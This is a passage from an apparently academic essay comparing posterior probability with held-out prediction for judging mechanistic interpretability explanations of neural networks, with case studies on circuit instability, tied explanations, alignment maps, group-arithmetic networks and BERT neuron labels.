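Under these conditions, the most probable statistical model can predict worse than a rival, so presumably the most probable explanation of a network can too. But networks differ from most of what statisticians study, because anyone with the weights can run the network on any input and change any internal value.

### Fitted parts

When an explanation has no parameters to fit, as with general relativity and Mercury's orbit, its evidence depends only on how well it predicted the data. Posterior probability and held-out prediction can then rank two such explanations differently only because of the prior, chance or a change in the kind of case being predicted. The effect of chance shrinks quickly as prompts are added. Suppose two explanations match the network's answer 95 and 90 per cent of the time, with the same error model and unrelated mistakes.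 The worse one will be ahead about 17 per cent of the time after 20 prompts, but only about 2 per cent after 200.

Most mechanistic explanations have fitted parts, and some of these are very large. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, counts 32,491 possible connections between the components of GPT-2 small, and a circuit is a selection from these. An alignment map recodes a layer's activations so that some of the new numbers represent a variable in a proposed algorithm, and it has far more to adjust than a circuit does.

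| Explanation of GPT-2 small | What researchers fit | Size of the fitted part |
|---|---|---|
| A rule about inputs and outputs | The error rate | 1 number |
| A circuit of 26 attention heads | Which of the 144 heads to include | 95 bits |
| A circuit of 200 connections | Which of the 32,491 connections to include | 1,751 bits |
| A linear probe for a yes-or-no property | The weights and a constant | 769 numbers |
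| A linear alignment map for one layer | A rotation of the 768 activations | 294,528 numbers |
| A sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features | The weights | About 38 million numbers |

The figures in bits treat every set of the given size as equally probable beforehand. The last row overstates the problem because researchers train autoencoders on large amounts of general text, not on the prompts for one behaviour. Picking 10 of the autoencoder's features to explain a behaviour adds only 124 bits.

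The search chose a circuit's connections because they fitted the data, so the comparison must include a penalty for that choice, even though the finished circuit is a fixed list with nothing left to learn. If the hypothesis is that some circuit of 200 connections produces the behaviour, the evidence averages over all such circuits and already includes the penalty. If the hypothesis names one particular circuit, the evidence leaves the penalty out, so the prior should include it. A researcher who finds a circuit and then gives it a high prior leaves out the penalty altogether, and the posterior will favour overfitted circuits. Lotfi and colleagues had the same problem when they tuned a prior to maximise the evidence.

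Including the bits needed to specify the circuit creates the opposite risk. Specifying 400 connections instead of 200 takes another 1,354 bits. If the larger circuit predicted better by 0.1 bits per prompt, the posterior would still favour the smaller one for roughly the first 13,500 prompts. This is the catch-up phenomenon again, with connections in place of character probabilities. A prior based on earlier work with similar circuits would shorten the delay. Both risks disappear if the researcher fixes the circuit and counts only the evidence from later prompts, because that evidence is itself a held-out score.

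### Many prompts, few kinds of prompt

With 13,500 independent cases, the evidence would favour the better predictor in most of the examples so far. It would be easy to collect that many prompts, but prompts built from a handful of templates are far from independent.

Interventions take more compute. Exactly measuring the effect of every connection in GPT-2 small takes two runs per connection per prompt, or about 6.5 million runs for 100 prompts. The model also has 528 million pairs of connections, and the effect of changing both connections in a pair need not be the sum of their separate effects. Researchers therefore usually search for circuits with a faster approximation, which estimates each connection's effect from how steeply the output responds to small changes.

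*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* measures how much circuits depend on the prompts chosen to find them. It covers GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. The tasks are the two-names task, subject–verb agreement, and completing a date with a later year than the one in the prompt. The overlap of two circuits is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. The circuit error is the share of prompts on which a circuit and the full network give different answers.

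| How the prompts varied | Mean overlap | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled from the same set, with replacement | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New sets from the same general source | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Reworded prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

At an overlap of 0.561, two circuits of equal size share about 72 per cent of their connections. Resampling with replacement repeats some prompts and omits about 37 per cent, so the first row shows the effect of scarce data. The low error in the last row is hard to interpret because the study did not reword the agreement task, on which the circuits for one Llama model erred about three-quarters of the time.

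The search settings mattered even more. For the date task in one Llama model, changing how the search averages effects and replaces activations reduced the overlap with a reference circuit to 0.086. The two circuits had 10 and 28 connections, so the overlap could have been at most 0.36. Yet their errors were almost the same, at 20 and 19 per cent.

Mahale ran a larger test of this kind on GPT-2 small and the two-names task, using 15,840 combinations of published settings, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits overlapped by 4 per cent. About 48 per cent of the circuits placed the behaviour mainly in early layers and 44 per cent mainly in late ones. Some of the low overlap is due to size, since a third of the circuits had only 10 connections, and a circuit of 10 cannot overlap by more than 5 per cent with a circuit of 200. But even among circuits of the same size, 27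 per cent of pairs differed in which layers were mainly responsible for the behaviour. Their behaviour was also nearly unrelated, with an agreement of 0.015 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using a simpler task in which the network must continue a repeated sequence. They drew the tokens from four bands of frequency in the training text, plus a mixed control, and ran the search three times per condition on five networks of 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, which gave 75 circuits. Of the connections that appeared in only one condition, 1 or 2 per cent turned up in all three searches. Yet when they added the connections found only for one band to the core shared by all conditions, accuracy on the other bands rose by 81 to 97 per cent as much as on the band itself. The searches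 seem to have selected from connections that do much the same job.

As a check, they trained small transformers on a task with two rules that used different components, and their tests detected the difference. Their evidence from agreement between circuits is weaker. In all but the smallest network, pairs of circuits were right or wrong together on 78 to 93 per cent of prompts, but the circuits were roughly 88 to 96 per cent accurate, so they would agree about that often even if their mistakes were unrelated. The circuits may therefore still fail on different prompts.

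For prediction, the stability of a circuit's outputs matters more than the stability of its list of connections. Swapping one connection for an equivalent one adds nothing to the variance term in expected squared error. This instability looks mostly harmless in the copying circuits but not in Mahale's. So data can be too scarce even when there are many prompts, but an unstable list of connections is not enough to show that it is.

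### Noise in a deterministic network

A trained network is deterministic, but this does not rule out the divergence when the explanation is incomplete. Under the Wu, Harris and McAuley inequality, omitting a real cause never improves prediction when the noise variance is zero, and a deterministic network has no noise in the usual sense. However, whatever an incomplete explanation leaves out varies from prompt to prompt, and this variation has much the same effect as noise.

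Suppose that a network's output is exactly the sum of 100 internal quantities, each multiplied by 0.1. Across prompts, the quantities vary independently, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Always predicting an output of zero gives an expected squared error of 1. Now suppose that an explanation correctly identifies 10 of the quantities, and a researcher estimates their multipliers by least squares from n prompts. The other 90 quantities contribute a variance of 0.9, and the expected squared error on a new prompt is

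0.9 × (n − 1)/(n − 11)

With 50 prompts the error is 1.13, so the partly correct explanation predicts worse than one that identifies nothing. It starts to do better after 101 prompts, and with 200 its error is 0.95. None of this depends on randomness in the network. An explanation that included all 100 quantities would recover every multiplier exactly from 100 prompts and make no errors afterwards. The problem therefore affects only explanations that leave something out, though including everything would hardly simplify the network.

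Real networks show this kind of variation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, the exact effect of a connection in GPT-2 small often had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. When the effect was estimated with the usual approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so part of the noise in circuit searches comes from the approximation.

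The leftover variation differs from ordinary noise in some ways. Rerunning the same prompt does not average it out, and a fuller explanation can account for some of it. It also tends to have a pattern, so an error model fitted to one kind of prompt may be wrong for another.

### Incomplete explanations and false ones

In most sciences, nobody can be sure that the truth is among the candidates. For a network, a researcher could guarantee that by including the full record of the computation as a candidate, but that record compresses nothing. The candidates that people compare are all misspecified, because researchers want a short explanation and so leave something out.

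An incomplete explanation can still be true. For example, "These heads direct attention away from the repeated name" may be true even if other heads also contribute. But the posterior concerns that sentence together with its error model. If the error model has a single rate for all prompts and the exceptions cluster in certain kinds of prompt, the combination is false even though the sentence about the heads is true.

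It is less clear that falsity alone causes rank reversals, because with enough data the posterior generally concentrates on the false candidate with the best expected log score. Before that point, the posterior can be overconfident, as Oelrich and colleagues described. This overconfidence is worst when the explanations are wrong in very different ways, as a circuit in early layers and a circuit in late layers could easily be.

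### Cases unlike the fitted ones

Most of the statistical results assume that later cases come from the same source as the earlier ones. Van Ommen (2014), in *Combining predictions from linear models when training and test inputs differ*, points out that AIC makes a stronger assumption, that the later inputs are the same ones used for fitting. For a model with d parameters, van Ommen replaces AIC's penalty of 2d with d + κ, where κ depends on how far the new input lies from the fitted ones. In a linear regression with n cases and noise variance σ², the prediction at the new input has variance κσ²/n.

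κ can be very large for a flexible model when the input is far from the fitted inputs. Suppose that 100 fitted inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the next input is 4. For a straight line, κ is 17, so the variance of the prediction is 0.17σ². For a curve that uses powers of x up to the sixth, κ is about 4,600 and the variance is 46σ². Averaged over the fitted inputs, the variances are only 0.02σ² and 0.07σ², so the extra flexibility adds little variance there.

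In one of van Ommen's simulations, the true curve was the absolute value of x, and the candidates were polynomials up to the sixth degree. A version of AIC chose a degree of 5.4 on average, and choosing the most probable polynomial gave a degree of about 3. Neither choice depended on where the next input would be. The corrected criterion chose a degree of 5.6 on average for an input of 0 and 0.5 for an input of 4. Van Ommen remarks that the search for the most probable model should not depend on the model's purpose, and so not on later inputs. This is reasonable if the aim is to find the truth, but the most probable model may then not suit the cases someone needs to predict.

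An ordinary random hold-out does not check this premise either. If every prompt in a collection has the same name order, so does every prompt in a randomly chosen tenth of it. Explanation B would score almost perfectly on the held-out prompts but fail on prompts with the names swapped. When later cases differ from the fitted ones, the posterior and the usual held-out score can therefore both favor an explanation that predicts the later cases badly.

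Researchers who study networks have an advantage here because they can write new kinds of prompt instead of waiting for them to occur, though they still have to think of those kinds.

### Explanations that tie

When two explanations give the same probability to every observation, as A and B did on the first twenty prompts, only the prior separates them, however many observations there are. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports a search for such ties in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then tried two ways of explaining the network.

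The researchers first looked for circuits, and found 85 parts of the network that computed XOR perfectly when run alone. For each one, they listed the ways of interpreting its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the activations, and counted 45,543 interpretations in all. They also took two hand-picked algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network where each one's intermediate steps might be. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm. A match counted only if changing the matched neurons altered the network's output in the same way that changing the step would alter the algorithm's.

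Larger networks had more ties. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once lowered the counts, perhaps because it left fewer spare neurons, but this effect levelled off after four gates.

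If all 45,543 interpretations of the XOR network have equal priors, each has a posterior probability of about 0.002 per cent. If instead the prior halves with each extra bit of description, and one interpretation is 10 bits shorter than the rest, which all have the same length, its posterior probability is 2 per cent. If it is 20 bits shorter, the probability is 96 per cent. The data are the same in each case, so these differences come entirely from the prior. Méloux and colleagues report that preferring simple or sparse explanations did not narrow the candidates to one in their experiments, and they doubt that using one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an explanation that gives an entirely different account.

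These are toy networks, but a counting argument suggests that ties should be common in language models too. GPT-2 small has about 2 to the power 1,751 possible circuits of 200 connections, but a thousand prompts with two possible answers each allow only 2 to the power 1,000 patterns of answers. Vast numbers of circuits must therefore share a pattern, although it may not be the network's own pattern. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves a similar result for circuits that do reproduce the network's behaviour. Many different sets of connections add up to nearly the same output, and if the network's answer scores clearly higher than the alternative, a small difference in output does not change the answer.

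*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests pre-trained language models from three families on ordinary questions. For each question, it takes the small group of neurons that an explanation would name and tries every subset. Alternative circuits were common when the network was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident, so they are somewhat less of a concern for explanations of confident behaviour. The margin argument does not account for this result, since it suggests there should be more alternatives when the margin is wide.

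*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that explanations which fit the observed data equally well can differ arbitrarily on unseen data. If they do, the prior favours the better predictor only if it was chosen well or by luck, and a rank reversal is as easy to produce as it was with A and B. If the explanations predict equally well on every possible case, no reversal can occur. Published disagreements, such as the one over how small networks do group arithmetic, matter most when the rival explanations would make different predictions on a test that nobody has run.

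### Mapping any algorithm onto any network

An almost unlimited number of explanations can tie when researchers can fit a sufficiently flexible alignment map. In the usual test, researchers replace the recoded values that stand for a variable in the algorithm with the values from another prompt. The test succeeds if the network then gives the output that the algorithm would give after the same replacement. Researchers have usually restricted the map to rotations because they assume that networks encode concepts as directions.

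*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that without any such restriction, every algorithm for a task passes this test perfectly on every network that solves the task. The theorem needs four further assumptions:

- the possible inputs can be listed one by one;
- no layer loses any information about the input;
- every layer can produce every output, given suitable activations;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.

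The result depends mostly on the assumptions about layers. If the activations still identify the input, a flexible enough map can in effect look up what the algorithm would do with it. If every output can also be produced by some activations, the map can select ones that give the right output, so the success comes from the map rather than the network.

The experiments tested how far this happens in Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million weights, using the algorithm that detects the order of the two names and answers accordingly. With a flexible map, the alignment was perfect on held-out prompts even for networks with random weights, which cannot do the task. A rotation came close to a perfect score only once the network had learned the task. So the restriction to rotations, which is effectively a prior, distinguished trained networks from random ones.

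In a smaller task about whether pairs of inputs are equal, however, one of the three algorithms never scored much above 50 per cent, apparently because the map was too small. The maps for the two-names task also scored badly when the test prompts contained only names absent from the fitting prompts. Their earlier success on held-out prompts had depended on a fit to familiar names, which the ordinary hold-out failed to expose but the new names revealed.

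A Bayesian could respond by penalising complicated maps, but the posterior would then depend on the penalty, and these experiments give no independent reason to prefer one penalty over another. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* notes that research on probes faced the same trade-off between simplicity and accuracy and never found a principled way to resolve it.

### The true mechanism or a useful surrogate

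Choosing an explanation by its predictive accuracy assumes that the purpose of an explanation is to predict. Realists think the aim is to find the mechanism the network really uses. Pragmatists think an explanation is a simpler substitute for the network, and that it is good if it helps people predict and control what the network does.

Realists can point out that a second network trained to imitate the first might predict its outputs almost perfectly and explain nothing. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanistic explanation as an account of how organised causal interactions among parts produce a phenomenon, which is more than a description of regularities. Knowing the parts also helps with unfamiliar inputs, since the network processes them with the same weights it uses on familiar ones. Realism has less to overcome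 here than in physics, because researchers can inspect every activation and weight instead of inferring hidden particles from a few instruments.

Pragmatists can reply that inspecting everything has not produced a unique explanation. Williams and colleagues, who agree with them here, argue that there is no single correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which level is the real one, and the best way to divide a network may likewise depend on whether someone wants to control its outputs or detect deception. Even so, according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which explanation does best is an objective matter once researchers have fixed the questions, the admissible explanations and the measure of error.

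The two sides have already disagreed about a real method, patching along directions in activation space. Critics showed that this patching can activate pathways that are normally dormant, so the resulting explanation may describe a mechanism the network does not ordinarily use. Defenders replied, among other things, that the explanation still let them predict and manipulate the network. Méloux and colleagues observe that much of the disagreement was about what the explanation was supposed to achieve.

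Much of the dispute disappears if prediction includes predicting the results of interventions. The imitating network would fail such a test, because its internal values need not correspond to those of the original. An explanation that relied on a dormant pathway would fail if the test included ablating that pathway on ordinary prompts. Passing the test would give realists the kind of evidence they want and pragmatists a surrogate that also works for control.

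The remaining explanations agree on every intervention anyone could perform. Méloux and colleagues compare them to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same results. A pragmatist can use whichever explanation is more convenient, while a realist would still want to know which one is right. Neither more data nor a better held-out test could settle that question.

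## Cases where a well-supported explanation failed on new inputs

Some published explanations of real networks looked well supported and then failed on new inputs. The studies below do not report posterior probabilities, so we have to judge from what the researchers measured instead whether each failure was a rank reversal.

### The standard for a true rank reversal

A true rank reversal needs two rival explanations of the same behaviour in the same network. One must score better on fit and simplicity when both are judged on the same data, and the other must predict held-out cases better.

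This section uses fit and simplicity as proxies for the posterior. If one explanation fits better and the other is simpler, which is more probable depends on the error model and the description language, as in the example of 95 hits against 90. The clearest cases are those where the favoured explanation is better on one measure and at least as good on the other, since almost any prior that rewards simplicity would then favour it.

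Many failures do not meet this standard. If researchers test a single explanation and it does worse on new cases, they have found overfitting or a distribution shift, but no rival that did better. If two rival explanations make the same prediction on every case tried so far, neither can be ahead on held-out cases.

Bushnaq and colleagues found two explanations for "The princess lost", and the shorter one failed under new interventions. This comes close to being a case of a well-supported explanation failing on new inputs. However, the search that produced the longer explanation had used the same kind of intervention, so the test was not held out for that explanation.

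### Two accounts of group arithmetic

A permutation of five items is a way of rearranging them, and there are 120 such permutations. Two permutations can be combined by applying one after the other, which gives another permutation. With this operation, the permutations form what mathematicians call a group. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to take two permutations, a and b, and output their combination, ab.

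The networks had one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Each neuron added a number that depended on a to a number that depended on b, then replaced the sum with zero if it was negative (ReLU). The result raised or lowered the logit of each of the 120 possible answers.

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network works with matrices:

1. It looks up a matrix for each permutation, ρ(a) and ρ(b). The matrices form what mathematicians call a representation, which means that multiplying them mirrors combining the permutations.
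2. It multiplies them to get ρ(ab).
3. For each candidate answer c, it computes the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c. The trace is largest when c is the right answer.

The logits were largely sums of such traces, as this account predicts. Traces from two representations, one with single numbers and one with 4 × 4 matrices, explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the logits. The same two representations accounted for almost all of the input weights. When the researchers removed the part of the neurons' activity that matched the 4 × 4 product matrix, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. The evidence was weakest for the multiplication itself, because the product explained only 11.3 per cent of the variance in the neurons tied to the 4 × 4 representation, and most of the rest reflected a and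 b separately.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same kind of network in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except for the representation that uses single numbers. They proposed that each neuron checks one fact about the answer, for instance whether the combined permutation moves item 1 to place 5. This depends only on where the first permutation moves item 1 and which place the second one moves to place 5. The neuron gives each of the five places a number, then adds the number for the first of these places and subtracts the number for the second. The two cancel exactly when the places match. Otherwise, the neuron or a partner with opposite signs becomes active, which rules out the 24 permutations that move item 1 to place 5. Twenty-five such checks are enough to identify the answer.

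A set like those 24 permutations is called a coset. The coset account predicts that a neuron's input will be the same for every permutation in a coset. Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on permutations of five items and 100 on permutations of six. More than 99.2 per cent of the neurons showed this pattern to some degree, and in most of these neurons the variation within cosets was less than a millionth of the total. Removing every neuron without the pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-item networks.

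The coset account and its rival both describe a correct method for combining permutations, and the networks had learned to combine them almost perfectly. The two accounts therefore predict the same answer for each of the 14,400 possible pairs of inputs, so no new input could distinguish them. Stander and colleagues intervened on the networks instead, and the results matched the coset account's predictions. They argued that the rival account did not predict one of these results, the fall in loss when they replaced ReLU with the absolute value.

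In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated the interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53. The results followed the same pattern, even though the coset account cannot be true of these networks. Since 53 is prime, this group has no cosets that a network could use.

| Intervention | Accuracy, permutations of five items | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
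|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the two sets of input weights | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one set | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both sets | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss in both groups. If an outcome is about as probable when an explanation is false as when it is true, observing it hardly changes the explanation's posterior probability. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but it gained little support by passing them.

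Wu and colleagues then found structure that both teams had missed. In the most common case, the network's weights contain five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, and each permutation shuffles these points. Every neuron corresponds to a pair of points, and a complete circuit needs all 25 pairs. The weights consist of matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed, because each permutation moves the points by a matrix. They are also constant on cosets, because all the permutations in a coset send a given point to the same place. A neuron's input weights have both properties exactly when they have the form that Wu and colleagues describe. Both earlier teams had found a real regularity, but neither had shown how the neurons combine to produce the answer.

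The new account also explains why networks in the first paper learned one representation far more often than another, even though both use 4 × 4 matrices. The common one needs at least 25 neurons and the rare one at least 100.

Wu and colleagues distinguished the accounts with a compact proof. They used each account to build an idealised network, calculated the right answer's lead over the other answers in it, and worked out a limit on how much the real network's logits could differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the lead exceeds this limit, the real network must be right. Across 100 networks, the proof based on the coset account gave a guaranteed minimum accuracy of 0 per cent every time. The proof based on the new account gave 50.4 per cent on average, with values near 100 for about half the networks and 0 for most of the others. This proof took 0.75 seconds per network, compared with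 2.20 for trying every input. In the 55 networks where inspection found no departure from the new account, the average guarantee was 91.7 per cent.

A guarantee of 0 per cent shows that the coset account is incomplete but does not refute it, because the calculation uses the worst case for everything an explanation does not specify. The new account is also incomplete for nearly half the networks. This dispute counts as a tie under the standard for a rank reversal, because neither early account predicted the network's answers better than the other. A more complete explanation replaced both.

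*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes a machine translation network whose choice of gender may depend on a direct signal or on profession as a proxy. Both interpretations are reproducible, and the paper argues that only their different predictions on unfamiliar inputs can show which one justifies an intervention.

### A neuron with several meanings

Researchers often explain a single neuron with just a label, which they choose by reading the texts that activate the neuron most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, did this for the language model BERT. In a collection of 164,246 questions from the website Quora, the ones that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In sentences from novels,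 the top ones described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

Other neurons behaved the same way. Two annotators looked for patterns in the ten sentences that most activated each of 25 randomly chosen neurons, with each set of ten drawn from one of four datasets. Both found a pattern 80 per cent of the time, and they found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the datasets. Both found a pattern 82 per cent of the time for random directions in activation space, but only 14 per cent of the time for randomly chosen sentences. A clear pattern is poor evidence that a neuron represents a concept, because random directions produce patterns about as often.

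Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the effect by noting that the four datasets occupy separate regions of BERT's activation space and that sentences close together in that space tend to be alike. Within each dataset, the most extreme sentences in any direction are therefore likely to resemble one another, but how they do so differs between datasets.

In this case, explanations fitted to one kind of text failed on another. It would be a rank reversal if one label for neuron 221 had fitted the Quora data best and another had predicted the neuron's activations better on other text, but Bolukbasi and colleagues did not score labels this way. The Wikipedia label would presumably have failed on novels too.

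The problem extends beyond single neurons and older networks. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) cite more recent findings that sparse autoencoder features depend heavily on the data, and evidence that a feature which affects a network's behaviour on one kind of text may not do so on another.

### Simplified networks that stop matching

A direct way to test an explanation is to build it into the network and see whether the behaviour changes. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested two-layer transformers this way after the networks had learned to close brackets in the right order. The 200,000 training strings contained 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The networks were nearly perfect on new arrangements of brackets and about 75 per cent accurate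 on deeper nesting.

The researchers concentrated on the second layer's single attention head, which finds the bracket that needs closing. An attention head compares a list of numbers for the current token, called a query, with a list for each earlier token, called a key. Friedman and colleagues simplified this process in three ways:

- They kept only the few directions in which the queries and keys varied most.
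- They sorted the queries and keys into clusters and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster.
- They made the head attend only to its highest-scoring token, instead of spreading its attention.

The first two simplifications were fitted to 1,000 training strings, while the third needed no fitting. With only four of the 32 dimensions left, the simplified network gave the same answer as the original on nearly all strings with familiar arrangements. It often disagreed on new arrangements, although the original still got nearly all of them right. The simplified versions captured whether a bracket's depth was odd or even but were less precise about the depth itself, so they tended to pick brackets two levels too high or too low.

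The version that attends to a single token matched the original network on new arrangements too. Nothing in it was fitted, so it also had the smallest Occam penalty, and simplicity and prediction favoured the same explanation. It matched the network less well on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. This makes it a worse explanation, because it gives right answers where the network makes mistakes.

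A rank reversal is easier to find when comparing the four-dimensional head with the full one. The full head's queries and keys come from two matrices with 2,048 numbers in all, while the four-dimensional version needs only 256. At 8 bits per number, its description is 14,336 bits shorter. If it agrees with the network on 99 per cent of familiar strings, and its misses are spread evenly over the other 19 closing brackets, it scores about 0.12 bits per prediction worse than the full head. If the prior halves with each extra bit, the posterior favours the four-dimensional version for roughly the first 116,000 predictions, even though the full head predicts new arrangements far better.

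This calculation depends on assumed values for the agreement rate and the prior. The winning alternative is the network's own attention head, so the choice is also about how much to simplify rather than which of two different mechanisms is right. Even so, this case is the closest to a true rank reversal among those from before 2025.

The researchers repeated the test on larger networks trained to predict the next character of computer code. They trained the networks on Java functions and tested them on three other languages. Simplified heads matched the original less well on the new languages, but deeper nesting in Java made no visible difference. The gap was largest for a head that helps copy names from earlier in the code. After simplification, the network agreed with the original on 75 per cent of characters in repeated names in Java, and on as few as 61 per cent in another language. Friedman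 and colleagues suggest that the gaps are larger when a prediction depends on one precise piece of context than when several local clues point to the same answer.

### The two-names circuit on altered prompts

The circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed for the two-names task consists of a list of attention heads and an algorithm that the heads are said to carry out, and either part can fail without the other. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested both parts on variants of the original prompts, including some on which the algorithm should fail.

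GPT-2 small handled even these variants, on which the algorithm should have failed. It reused all of the circuit's components and mechanisms, with only some additional input connections. Nainani and colleagues attribute its success to a further mechanism, which they call S2 Hacking.

The list of components therefore generalized to new inputs better than the algorithm did. This matters because only the algorithm predicts the model's output. A rule such as "output the name that occurs once" makes no prediction when both names occur twice, even if the list of heads is accurate. This case is not a rank reversal, though, because the list and the algorithm are parts of one explanation, not competing explanations.

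The success looks more limited in light of the 2026 findings of Franco and colleagues on name order and of Zhang and colleagues on the network's mistakes. The same components can be involved across many prompts even if no single explanation of their steps holds for all of those prompts.

### Predictions that held up

Li and colleagues tried to use networks' activations on familiar inputs to predict how the networks would treat unfamiliar ones. They trained 270 small transformers to judge whether a string of brackets was valid. Every training string either was properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could succeed by checking the nesting or by counting. The 1,000 test strings had equal numbers but improper nesting, so a network that only counted would wrongly accept them.

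"It counts" and "it checks the nesting" explain the training data equally well for each of these networks. To choose between them, Li and colleagues looked at attention from the end of each string. In some networks, an attention head separated the positions where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones from the other positions. If a head did this on at least 80 per cent of the relevant familiar strings, they predicted that the network would check the nesting.

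Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with such a head rejected most of the test strings. Of all the networks that rejected most of the strings, 68 per cent had such a head. The 96 per cent is in effect a posterior probability, estimated from a population of networks instead of an assumed prior and error model. In this case, the explanation that the evidence favoured also predicted behaviour on new inputs.

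A second task gave weaker support. Li and colleagues studied 79 larger networks that turn statements into questions, for instance by changing "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" to "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" The training sentences did not show whether to move the first auxiliary verb or the one in the main clause. Some networks had a head that attended to the main clause's auxiliary, and 76 per cent of those used the main-clause rule on new sentences. The reported figures imply that about 40 per cent of the networks without the head also used that rule, as did about 67 per cent of all 79 networks.

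The successful predictions did not depend on finding the mechanism. The bracket networks had two main types of predictive head. Flattening the attention so that heads attended equally to all earlier tokens made networks with one type worse at rejecting the test strings, as expected if those heads help to check the nesting. It made networks with the other type better at rejecting them. Heads of this second type were just as good a sign that a network would check the nesting, even though they interfered with the check. Someone who thought that such a head carried out the nesting rule would therefore have predicted the network's outputs correctly but been wrong about the effect of flattening its attention. In the question task, ablating the predictive heads changed behaviour by less than one percentage point.

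A researcher who tried the same interventions only on familiar bracket strings could easily have concluded that the heads did not matter. Flattening the attention reduced accuracy on those strings by only 0.6 per cent on average, and its effects on familiar and new strings were weakly correlated, at 0.24.

In one comparison in the study, the ranking of two predictors reversed. Li and colleagues compared the attention-head rule with a statistical model that used only the network's training settings: the number of layers, the number of heads per layer and the weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. They scored each predictor by the probability that it ranked a randomly chosen network that checks the nesting above a randomly chosen network that does not, so 0.5 is chance.

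| Predictor | Held-out networks, familiar settings | Held-out networks, unseen settings |
|---|---|---|
| Training settings | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Attention-head rule | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Other attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |

The model based on training settings is simple and predicted better than its rival on familiar settings but worse on unseen ones. The design of the test made the worse result almost inevitable. All the networks in an unseen setting had the same number of layers and the same weight decay, so the model could tell them apart only by the number of heads per layer, which had no significant effect on the rule they learned. The reversal was also between two ways of predicting differences between networks, rather than two mechanistic explanations, since training settings don't describe how any one network works.

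Evidence about causes can still help predict a network's errors on new inputs. Li and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Jing Huang and colleagues, in which features with a causal role on familiar inputs predicted errors on simulated unfamiliar inputs better than features without such a role. They also describe 2026 work by Wes Gurnee and colleagues, who predicted a specific failure from a network's attention patterns and confirmed the prediction by constructing a visual illusion for the network.

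## Held-out tests that detect an overfitted explanation

Suppose a search compares 1,000 circuits that each match the network's answer on 90 per cent of all prompts, and that their mistakes are independent. In about 86 per cent of such searches, the best circuit on a set of 100 prompts will match the network at least 98 times. On 100 new prompts, the same circuit will match about 90 times, because its higher score on the first set came from picking the luckiest candidate. The effect would be smaller for real circuits, which share components, but it is the basic reason to trust held-out data more than data used to choose the circuit.

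### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers of science have long argued about whether data support a hypothesis more strongly if they weren't used to construct it. In their terms, a hypothesis accommodates data if someone designed it to fit them, and predicts data if it fits them without being designed to. A hypothesis can therefore predict data that were already known. Astronomers knew about the irregularity in Mercury's orbit before Einstein developed general relativity, but he apparently did not use it to construct the theory, so in this sense the theory predicted it.

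Data can be strong evidence for a hypothesis that was built to fit them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* describes an example from Colin Howson, in which someone draws many tickets from an urn and uses the share of black tickets drawn as an estimate of the share in the urn. The data support this estimate very well, even though it was derived from them.

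So why does prediction often seem more impressive? Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, answer that accommodation is a defective method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. They imagine two scientists. Penny builds a theory from part of the data and accurately predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers from all of it. Which theory to prefer depends on what else we know:

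- If the two theories are identical, it makes no difference how each scientist arrived at hers.
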